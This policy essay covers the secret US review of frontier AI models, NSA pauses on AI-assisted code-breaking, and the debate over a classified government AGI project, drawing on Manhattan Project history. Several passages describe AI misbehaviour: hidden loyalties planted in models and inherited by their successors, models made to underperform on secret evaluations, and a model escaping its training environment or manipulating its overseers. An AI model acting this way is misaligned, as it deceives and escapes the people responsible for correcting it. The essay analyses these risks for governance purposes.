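Outsiders know the framework's contents through leaks. Several people briefed on the August meetings described them to Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). By their account, a covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Open models are exempt. During the review, the model sits in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and "employees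 would be limited" in their access. A mixed group of administration officials carries out the review.

The leaked definition doesn't quite match the order. A classified threshold on a hacking test should give a definite answer for each model, whereas "national security risks" could cover almost anything. One of Axios' sources said in September that the definition amounted to the government telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials have a precise threshold that they have not shared with companies or decide case by case.

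Two of the leaked details affect how much anyone can learn about unreleased models. As Nolan reads it, the limit on employees seems to apply to the company's own staff, which would mean that fewer insiders know what a model can do during the weeks when the government is deciding how to handle it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are close to release, not early versions. A company that used a powerful model internally for months without planning to sell it might never have to show it to the government, so officials could know little more than the public about internal deployment.

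It was also unclear in August who the trusted partners would be and whether they could include foreign governments. When Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

Members of Congress, including Sen. Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had been asking about the review since the summer. The framework was still unreleased on 6 October, when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two senators were asking how far the industry had influenced it. A week later, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

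By then, Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, had requested the records and sued for them, and the White House science office had handed over 132 pages. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), officials had blacked out nearly everything except the names of two people involved in the discussions.

### The case for keeping the framework confidential

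Officials have good reason to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and escape review, and realistic hacking tests may contain working attacks. Officials also have reason to hide some results, since a list of what a new model can break into would help criminals.

A Semafor columnist defended the confidentiality on related grounds. In his view, nobody can yet certify an AI model as safe, and private companies know much more about AI safety than the government does. He argued that the review mainly gives the government early knowledge of new models' abilities in cyber attack and defense, which any government would want to keep private. He conceded that the secrecy does little for public confidence, since nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods.

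His argument justifies keeping the findings secret, but not the rules. The government could publish which kinds of model a company should submit, who reviews them, how long the review takes and how it picks trusted partners without revealing anything about any model's abilities. It did not treat these rules as classified. On 9 September, in its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition that included conservative-leaning groups and consumer advocates asked Trump to publish them.

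Keeping the rules secret also causes problems that keeping the tests secret does not. Smaller companies told Nolan they worried that customers would come to prefer "government-approved" closed models, and they could not check what approval involved. Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes a political danger in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Without public rules, an administration could name its own party a trusted partner before an election, leave out the other party, and tell nobody. Conner offers this as a hypothetical, and there is no evidence that it has happened, but published criteria would make such favoritism much easier to spot.

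Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects to secret evaluations as well as secret rules, because the public cannot judge whether the tests are any good. Officials could partly answer her objection by letting independent experts with security clearances check the tests and publish an overall verdict without revealing any questions.

### Whether companies can refuse

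Formally, any developer can decline the review. Just Security argues that the president could lawfully have made it compulsory only under a statute, either an existing one, which the order doesn't rely on, or a new one from Congress. It also argues that courts would quickly block an attempt to do so without one. But courts can act only if someone sues, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill has good reasons not to.

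The Center for American Progress calls the review voluntary in name only. Two weeks after the June export controls took Anthropic's two models off the market, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit the release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a public post and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, after the administration approved.

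OpenAI may have acted out of fear, but it may instead have shared the government's concerns or wanted to be on good terms with a large customer. Altman's post shows that the company would have released the model more widely if nobody had asked it not to. Any developer could also see from Anthropic's case what the government was able to do to a company that displeased it.

One report suggests that the government has gone further in private. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. He added that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He did not name any models or sources.

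"Pulled back" may refer to the already public events involving the two Anthropic models and GPT-5.6. "Rejected" would be new, because no company has announced that the government turned a model down. If the government did reject one, officials did something the order expressly does not authorize, and customers could not have noticed because they never had the product. The claim is plausible, given how readily companies complied in June, but it should carry little weight until a company, an official or a document confirms it.

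Intelligence officials have gained a larger public role in AI policy. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026), its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The week before, Trump said AI executives had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. VandeHei infers that the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton, who oversees the agency.

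### The cryptography pause

Encryption protects data because reading it without the key requires solving a mathematical problem that is too hard in practice. If someone finds a shortcut, the protection weakens everywhere at once. In 2026 AI companies began to find shortcuts.

According to VandeHei, the administration and the companies had been discussing the matter privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, that they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

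The administration then asked the companies to pause. VandeHei was unsure whether all of them did, but two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three had paused at the NSA's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, published by Geo News, 2026). One source said that Anthropic had held back AI-powered cryptography work since October, and both said that Google's cryptography research had nearly stopped in November. Only anonymous sources support the dates and the NSA's role in the pauses. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI referred it to a public statement that does not mention a pause.

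On 30 November The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had paused work on possible breakthroughs. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had "disclosed discoveries" affecting some cryptography in current use, and said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). They need not conflict, because a weakness that takes years to exploit can be serious for anyone whose messages must stay secret for decades without being an emergency for most people. On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA was behind the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic.

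On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave the first on-the-record account in a joint statement. They wrote that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, so they are as old as the methods themselves. The companies had reported them promptly to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They said the findings were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, a newer family of encryption methods that NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now intend to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had planned.

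Neither company has named the affected methods, published how it attacked them or given exact dates for the discoveries. The statement would still help a foreign laboratory decide where to use its computing power, perhaps more than intended. It confirms that shortcuts exist and that two teams found them with AI, and it rules out both the post-quantum standards and Anthropic's recent published work on a related branch of mathematics. The government made a similar disclosure when its lawsuit against *The Progressive* confirmed that Morland's bomb design was right. This time, officials had little choice, because they could not persuade the world to replace its encryption without giving a reason.

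On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering lasting restrictions and had shared its proposals with the companies. Its two sources described three measures:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding from AI-assisted code-breaking.
- Companies would limit the ability of commercial users to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms with their models.

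The companies say they have already begun to do the last of these. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. If the government required clearances, this would be its strictest control on cryptography since the 1990s, when it tried to restrict the export of strong encryption and eventually gave up.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

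The NSA has previously asked to review research before publication. After the 1978 secrecy orders against Davida and Nicolai failed, the agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, wanted an agreement with academic cryptographers. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group, made up of representatives of mathematics and computing societies, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group discussed a law restricting publication of the most sensitive work, but in February 1981 it recommended a voluntary system instead, as an experiment.

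Under that system, authors could send the NSA their manuscripts before publication. The agency would reply quickly and explain any objection as far as secrecy allowed. A small advisory committee could look at disagreements, but the author made the final decision on whether to publish. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He considered any restraint on private research unnecessary and thought the agency should do its job by staying ahead of other researchers.

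The system proved mild. Many cryptographers never used it, and the NSA objected to few of the papers it received. The system also did little to slow open cryptography, which grew enormously over the following decades.

The best-known dispute shows that a voluntary system puts more pressure on companies than on professors. In 1989 Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer at Xerox, wrote a paper on fast encryption methods, and Xerox submitted it for review. The NSA asked the company not to publish it. Xerox agreed, and Merkle could not veto the decision. But a reviewer passed on a copy that reached John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it on the internet. The methods appeared at an academic conference the next year.

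The 2026 proposals would apply much earlier in the research process than the 1981 system did. In the 1980s, the NSA read finished papers, after researchers had done the work and discussed it with colleagues. A clearance requirement would limit who may do the research at all. The NSA also has far fewer people to persuade. Academic cryptographers were spread across many universities, each with its own traditions of free publication, whereas three companies hold most of the relevant models and can halt a line of research with an internal message.

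### Altman, Soghoian and the value of delay

In a podcast broadcast on 6 December, Altman defended the government's role, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and saying the government was right to decide "who sees what when". He described encryption as something of a special case, so he was not defending government control over AI research in general. Altman has an interest in the matter because his company needs the administration's cooperation to release its models.

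Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that American ones could not.

Each of them has some historical support. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, invented a form of public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without sharing a key first. GCHQ kept it secret, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently found the same method and published it in 1977. On the other hand, IBM's designers had discovered a powerful technique for attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, by 1974, and kept it secret after consulting the NSA. This voluntary agreement kept the technique out of the open literature for some 15 years,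 until outsiders published it around 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, gave this account in 1994.

Soghoian is right that such a monopoly cannot be permanent, and AI probably shortens it. IBM's secret lasted while few people outside government were looking. In 2026 two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that anyone with a strong enough model can make such discoveries fairly easily. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Epoch AI estimates an average gap of seven months, which is still short.

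A government might be content with a delay, though. Organizations around the world are replacing their encryption, and each month without a published attack gives banks, hospitals and software companies more time to switch to the new standards. If American secrecy held back a working attack until most of them had finished, it would have been useful even if China found the same mathematics soon afterward. This is a better argument for the NSA's request than Altman's general appeal to national security, but it supports only a temporary limit on publishing attacks. It doesn't support stopping the research, because defenders need to know which methods are weak and how urgently to replace them. The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI is in tension with Altman's remarks because it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries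 from making similar discoveries.

The pause has already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, according to one of Reuters' sources, at a time when there is particular reason to check old algorithms. Another drawback of the first-look proposal is that the NSA, which also breaks foreign codes, could exploit a new weakness for a while before letting the companies warn the public. Nothing in the reporting shows that the agency plans to do this, and it published the December warning sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. A fixed disclosure deadline would still be a more reliable safeguard than the agency's restraint.

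### How close the proposals come to born secrecy

A source told Reuters that the government might bar some non-American cryptographers from reading their own work by classifying it. This resembles Quist's physicist, who might not be allowed to possess the bomb design she had just drawn, though the comparison with nuclear law is less exact in other respects.

| | Restricted Data | 1981 voluntary review | NSA proposals, as reported |
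|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Atomic Energy Act | None needed | Unknown |
| When control begins | When the information exists | When an author submits a manuscript | Before the work starts, for people without clearances |
| Who is covered | Everyone | Authors who choose to take part | People in the AI industry, and perhaps others |
| Author's access to the work | Possibly lost | Kept | Possibly lost for some foreigners |
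| Penalty | Up to life in prison | None | Unknown |
| Public notice for private work | Required by regulation | None | Unknown |

The clearance proposal would be stricter than the born-secret doctrine in one respect. It would stop a cryptographer without the required clearance from starting research, while the doctrine at least lets a physicist do hers.

The first-look proposal is closer to the government's old policy on isotope separation than to full born secrecy. That policy required a report only once a new method worked. Similarly, cryptographers would work until they found something significant, and officials would then decide what to do with it, so the information would not be secret from birth. But until the NSA ruled, a cautious company would treat every promising result as secret, because it could not know the outcome.

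The largest difference is that the Atomic Energy Act binds even people who never agreed to secrecy, while no comparable statute covers cryptography. To classify a company's privately funded discovery, the NSA would therefore generally need the company to accept a classified contract or sell the government an interest in the results. If the NSA tried to silence an unwilling university researcher, it would probably face the same prior-restraint objections as any other censor.

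For an employee, that legal difference may matter little. AI companies generally own what their researchers produce, so a company can agree to secrecy without asking the researcher, as Xerox did with Merkle's paper. A foreign cryptographer at an American AI company could lose access to months of her own work through an agreement between her employer and an agency she has never dealt with. To her, this would look much like a born-secret law, except that she could not read the rule or find out who had applied it.

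A rule meant to keep discoveries away from foreign rivals could push some of the people best able to repeat them toward those rivals. US companies employ foreign experts all over the world, and Reuters noted that the companies would have to seek exemptions for these employees or restrict key research to American staff. A company could lock an excluded researcher out of its files and hold her to her nondisclosure agreement, but she would still remember the mathematics, and the company could not stop her from returning home and joining a laboratory that wanted to solve the same problem.

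## The case for and against a classified government AI project

The NSA's proposals would require security clearances for one line of research at a few companies. Some people expect or want the US government to go much further and develop the most capable AI itself, at secure sites with vetted staff. They usually call the goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at practically all intellectual work.

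### Proposals since 2024

The best-known case for a government project is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, the 165-page essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He predicted that a government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure location and accept extreme vetting and constant monitoring. He did not expect the government to seize the AI companies. They might "voluntarily" merge, or form a joint venture with the government and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. Either arrangement would still be nationalization in the sense of effective state control.

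Aschenbrenner did not propose to hide the project's existence. He expected Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, warned against keeping the project from Congress as the Manhattan Project had been, and suggested that the Senate confirm key officials.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members approved. The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of nearly all others under the Defense Production Act's priority system. The recommendation does not mention classification. A commissioner told Axios (2025) that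 the program would work through contracts with AI companies and that the executive branch would settle the details. Those details could include secrecy, since officials can already classify work they pay for.

Later proposals focus more on who would share control. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposed a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considered a project run by several governments, and one of its notes, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the series as work in progress and does not plan to develop most of it further.

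By early December 2026 the US government had announced no single AGI project, though it might not announce a classified one. The nearest public program is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025. It is also compared to the Manhattan Project, but it aims to apply AI to scientific research. Aschenbrenner went into finance and by October 2025 had a $1.5 billion hedge fund, according to Fortune (2025).

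The need for funding has turned out to be a poor reason for a state project. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats Aschenbrenner's figure that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4 percent of US economic output at their peaks. Today that would be about $100 billion a year, roughly what investors had committed to Stargate, a private data center venture. The case for a government project therefore depends on what a state can do that a well-funded company cannot.

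### Protecting weights and dangerous knowledge

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is almost enough to justify the project. In his view, AI companies protect their secrets so badly that China could steal their model weights and best methods. He argues that no company could withstand the full effort of a foreign intelligence service, because it can't vet and monitor its staff as a state can or defend a data center against physical attack. Belfield cites a scale of five security levels from the research organization RAND. In 2024 no AI company had reached level three, which would probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, and stopping the most capable states requires level five.

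A state could also keep dangerous AI abilities from the public. Aschenbrenner expects advanced models to help beginners make biological weapons and to hack critical systems without human help. He would reserve military uses for the government and let companies develop civilian ones after the initial danger had passed. He would also offer other countries a share of the benefits if they agreed not to build their own superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person).

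This part of the plan assumed that models with published weights would trail the best closed models by about two years. The gap has averaged four months in 2026, according to Epoch AI's index. A secure facility could therefore keep a dangerous ability from the public only briefly, unless the government also stopped other developers from publishing their weights.

One secure project may not be safer than several secure companies. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson agree that a single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more government help. But it would be a more attractive target, so China might attack it earlier and harder, and a big enough project could have more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. The government could instead provide or require strong security at several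 companies. On balance, Hadshar and Davidson think centralization would do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China.

The Manhattan Project is a hard test of the security claim because it had much of what Aschenbrenner asks for. Its bomb laboratory at Los Alamos stood on an isolated mesa in New Mexico, behind fences and guards, and the Army censored the staff's mail. Soviet intelligence still had several sources there, and Moscow knew about the project while Harry Truman, then vice president, did not. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who arrived with the British team in 1944, gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the first test. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist, approached the Soviets on his own initiative. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, sketched parts of the explosive system. In August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded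 a close copy of the American bomb, about four years earlier than the CIA had thought most likely.

These men had passed the security checks, and their jobs gave them access. British officials had vouched for Fuchs, and the Americans accepted their word. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, had also persuaded General Groves to let scientists discuss problems across divisions so that they could solve them quickly. This let Fuchs learn about much more than his own calculations. An AI project would also have to choose between strictly limiting researchers to what they need to know and letting them share enough to work well.

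Historians generally estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union only a year or two in building its atomic bomb. Much of the remaining delay came from mining uranium, building reactors and producing plutonium, work that spies could not do for it. Someone who stole an AI model's weights would avoid most of the equivalent work.

Model weights are harder to smuggle out than a bomb design. Klaus Fuchs could put the essentials of the bomb on a few pages, but nobody can memorize a frontier model, and a data center can limit how much data leaves it. State security would probably keep weights from criminals and weak governments, and might keep them from China for a while. Training methods would be much harder to contain, because an expert can carry them in his head.

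Leaks of methods also threaten the plan to use an American lead for safety. Aschenbrenner wants the project to be able to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems before it builds the next model. According to Hatz, Toby Ord rejected plans that leave safety work until just before powerful AI arrives, because he expected key ideas to leak. Such leaks would leave the project hardly any time for that work before rivals caught up.

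Outsiders would find it hard to judge whether a classified project was secure. Theodore Hall, a Manhattan Project physicist, passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. The FBI identified him from decrypted Soviet cables around 1950, but the government never charged him, probably because a trial would have revealed that it could read the cables. The public learned about him only in the 1990s.

### Whether a state is more accountable than a company

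Aschenbrenner's other main argument is about who should command superintelligence. He expects it to be the most powerful military weapon in existence, and democracies decided long ago that elected governments should control the military. He therefore considers it more radical to trust private executives with that power than to give it to the government. Governments answer to constitutions, courts and laws that have lasted for centuries, whereas a chief executive answers to a board. He notes that the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested", apparently referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then had to take him back.

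Aschenbrenner has a good point about companies. Nobody elects their executives, and a company whose AI could overpower the government would be beyond the reach of any law. But voters and courts can hold officials to account only for what they know about, and classification restricts what they know. Aschenbrenner partly accepts this, since he wants Congress to know about the project. But members could know that it exists without knowing what its models could do or whose instructions they followed.

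He also lists generals who refuse illegal orders among the checks on government. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar think advanced AI could remove this check. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Forethought published in April 2025, they observe that nobody has ever seized a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police, officials and technicians, and any of them may refuse, stall or warn others. If AI can do their jobs, a leader no longer needs their cooperation. The paper covers coups by heads of state and military commanders as well as by the heads of AI companies.

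They identify three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

- Leaders could openly build AI systems that obey them personally and not the law or the institution. An official who replaced reluctant staff with such systems would have a workforce that never refused.
- Someone could secretly give AI systems a hidden loyalty. Systems that help to build their successors could pass it on, so an early act of sabotage might spread to models that the military later relied on.
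- A small group could have exclusive access to abilities that help in seizing power, such as planning, hacking and weapons design.

A classified project would be especially exposed to the third danger because it concentrates capability by design. Fewer independent experts could examine its models, so a hidden loyalty would also be harder to find. Classification would not necessarily make openly obedient AI more likely, but it would limit who could object to such AI.

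The argument depends on whether AI can replace enough of the people a coup needs. AI agents can already do much of the work of programmers, but they cannot yet occupy a parliament or guard prisoners. The risk is more immediate from a leader who abuses existing powers than from an outsider who wants to overthrow the state. A sitting president would need less physical force and could benefit much sooner from AI that monitored opponents and staffed agencies whose employees had resigned.

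The coup argument supports having several organizations with comparable AI, each with some view of what the others are doing. It does not by itself support private development, because a company's chief executive could misuse loyal AI too. The three authors recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let auditors look for hidden loyalties, share powerful abilities among several institutions and disclose what their systems can do. They want these rules in place early, while nobody knows who would gain from breaking them.

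In February 2026, in a dispute that tested how much a company's refusal can constrain the government, the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and excluded it from government contracts. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, interprets this as a decision that private companies' usage policies would not limit national security work, and predicts a permanent split between commercial AI and a classified government track. One dispute is weak evidence for a permanent split, but Grogan also points out that a government with its own copy of a model's weights no longer depends on the developer's policies.

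Supporters of a government project could fairly say that elected officials, not a contractor, should decide how the military uses AI. Critics could answer that the dispute became public because the company and the government were separate. Anthropic's refusal did not prevent anything by itself, since the government could turn to other suppliers, but it made public that the government wanted something the company would not agree to. In a classified project, the developer and the user would not be separate in this way, and any refusal would stay within the project.

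### One project or several

In a 2024 note, Hadshar and Davidson weigh these dangers against the main benefit of centralization, which is less racing between companies. American companies that compete to release models may neglect safety, and a single project would end that competition. They think the gain could be smaller than it seems, because teams inside the project might still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also gives companies reasons to test each other's products and publish safety research.

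A government project could widen or narrow the West's lead over China. A project that pooled all Western chips might move faster and build a larger lead, which would let it slow down later, when the models became dangerous. But China might pool its own chips in response, and a large bureaucracy might lose the advantage. A government that had justified the project as a race against China would also find it politically harder to pause.

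The note argues more confidently that a single project would concentrate power. No Western rival would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose its misconduct. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. And it would be closer to the government than several companies could be, partly because there is only one president to deal with.

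Forethought tentatively concludes, in a note it describes as rough, that centralization is "probably net bad" because of this concentration, but adds that nobody should be confident either way. The conclusion depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. The note puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, a lower estimate than many of the authors' colleagues give. Someone who thought the chance was much higher, and believed that one project would be more careful than several, could reasonably accept more concentration in return.

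The note suggests ways to make a single project less dangerous. The project could do only the initial training and safety testing, and share models close to its best with several companies, which would adapt them and sell access. It could also disclose its capabilities and risk analyses widely. The note expresses doubt that anything would make a project keep these promises once it had become very powerful. Classification would make the promises difficult even to adopt, because companies cannot sell the public access to a secret model. The case against centralization is therefore stronger for a classified project than for the one Forethought analyzed.

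Secrecy would also shut out most independent safety research, which depends on released models. A classified project could hire many of these researchers, and cleared staff could study the models more deeply than most outsiders can today. But few foreign citizens could join, nobody outside could repeat the experiments, and staff who found a serious flaw could not warn companies whose models might share it. Hatz reports that the AI governance researchers Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy can severely damage both deliberation within an organization and trust between countries. They say excessive secrecy was one reason support faded for the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control.

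Belfield compared private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He ranked national projects first for security but last for avoiding international conflict, hostile competition and misuse by whoever runs them. Private projects came last for legitimacy, security and safety, and first only for feasibility. Allied projects came first on everything except security and feasibility. These rankings are one scholar's judgments, but they show that someone who trusts a state to protect model weights may have less trust in how it would use them.

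His partnership relies on outsiders with bargaining power. Allies and investors would demand information and consultation before they contributed, and the United States needs things allies have, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. In the Manhattan Project, Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists, but they had no part in the decisions and could not get the bomb afterward. Allies could check an AI project only if they could still withdraw something it needed.

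### Safeguards that only insiders could check

A government might go ahead despite these objections, so it matters whether it could build good controls into the project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven safeguards, drawing on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance. It takes no position on whether the project should exist and largely leaves out concentration of power. The last column of the table discusses who could confirm that each safeguard was working if the project were classified.

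| Safeguard | How it would work | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical teams report on a schedule, after set increases in computing power, and when a listed ability appears | Project leaders and auditors |
| Pause protocols | Any technical worker can stop a training run, and longer pauses need more senior approval | Technical staff and the board |
| Board oversight | A civilian board of experts, set up by Congress, approves major training runs and internal uses | The board and whoever it may inform |
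| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks compliance and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Auditors, and Congress through their reports |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts track rival countries and plan for crises | Intelligence officials |
| Verification project | Scientists develop ways to check compliance with AI treaties | Outside scientists and foreign partners |
| Automated research plan | The board limits how far AI may speed up its own development | The board and safety teams |

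The pause protocols depend least on outsiders, because the people who would notice a danger could act on it themselves, and leaders also have reason to avoid a disaster that might kill them. Hastings-Woodhouse borrows the idea from Toyota, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production. In the AI project, a junior engineer who saw a model trying to break out of its training environment could have the run halted through one designated contact. The contact would stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Only the board could extend or end a long pause.

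Emergency reporting should also work in secret, because governments already send urgent warnings through classified channels. The United States set up the CRITIC system in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. A similar channel could carry warnings about an AI model if leaders wanted to hear them.

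Both safeguards become much weaker if the project's leaders are the problem. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal dissent process modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a three-person panel reviews an employee's objection and a representative can speak for anyone who wants to stay anonymous. This process suits a technical dispute about whether a model is safe to train much better than an employee's suspicion that the director is building a personally loyal model, because the panel, the auditors and the appeal would all be inside the same organization. Existing law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to show when experts disagree. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

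The board would have more independence. Congress would give it binding authority, and a supermajority of its members would have to approve each major step after reading a safety case, a structured argument that the step is acceptably safe. One model for appointing members is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five members need Senate confirmation. That precedent became less reassuring in June 2025, when Trump dismissed commissioner Christopher Hanson without citing a cause. If a president removed a member of a secret board for voting against a training run, the public might learn of the dismissal but not the reason.

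Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the board would judge only technical safety and leave strategic uses of the models to others. This is meant to stop the board from becoming too powerful, but a model that reliably obeyed a president's unlawful orders could pass every technical test.

An inspector general could fill part of that gap. By law, inspectors general can demand records and take complaints from whistleblowers, and the Defense Department's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, with a public version that leaves out sensitive material. Audit is therefore the only safeguard on the core project with an established way of reporting to outsiders. An ordinary inspector general's office would lack the expertise to judge an AI project, so she suggests a special inspector general for it.

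Limits on automated research would be the hardest for outsiders to trust. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that if AI made development 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it, so she wants a hard limit on the speed-up. A project that believed it was racing China would be under constant pressure to raise that limit, and outsiders could not tell whether it had done so.

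The belief in a race might be wrong. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that exaggerated fears of German and Soviet progress had made the work less cautious. The analysts who track China's progress would therefore be separate from the teams that build AGI, which would give them less incentive to exaggerate. But both groups would still report to leaders whose careers depend on the race.

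The same analysts would also plan how to respond to a coup from within the project, which might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Such a plan could stop a rogue engineer or director, but not a president, who could read it in advance and would command the troops it relied on.

The verification project does best on this test because it could work largely in the open. Hastings-Woodhouse would put it at a national laboratory, outside the core project and with lighter security, to develop devices and inspection methods that let countries check each other's AI work. One precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways to measure nuclear explosions while their governments remained rivals. Similar tools for data centers might let outsiders confirm that a classified project had stopped a training run without seeing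 the model's weights, but they would not show whose instructions the finished models followed.

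## What legislatures can learn about a classified project

A classified AI project would need money, and the US government may spend only what Congress appropriates, so legislators could in principle find out about such a project and stop it by refusing to fund it. Congress had the same power during the Second World War, yet nearly all its members voted to fund the atomic bomb without knowing it.

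### How Congress paid for the atomic bomb

The War Department at first paid for the bomb without asking Congress for money for it, using funds that Congress had voted for the Army Corps of Engineers and for a broad category called "Expediting Production". By early 1944 the project needed more money than officials could quietly divert, so they went to the leaders of Congress. In February Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the Army's chief of staff George Marshall and the science administrator Vannevar Bush briefed three House leaders. Stimson and Bush briefed four senators in June.

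In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson described how officials wanted congressional leaders to hide $800 million for the project under "Expediting Production" and discourage questions about it. One senator was invited by telephone an hour before the meeting and told not to let even his staff know where he was going. Edmondson read the floor debates on the bill and found nobody who had questioned the item. Speaker Sam Rayburn later recalled that he caught one of the informed members with a reporter and told the reporter that a good American would not write about the secret. The reporter did not write about it.

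These few members learned from the briefings what the project was for but had no way to judge it. Senator Elmer Thomas had never heard of fission before the meeting, according to his memoir, and had to trust Stimson and Bush.

Other members could see that something very large was going on. In *Manhattan district*, a memo to Stimson, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson (1945) described growing impatience in Congress. About 120,000 people worked at the project's sites, and constituents had passed on rumors of waste and expensive housing. Earlier that February, officials had told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far. They then declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee did not object. Its members knew the project existed and roughly how large it was, but not what it was meant to produce.

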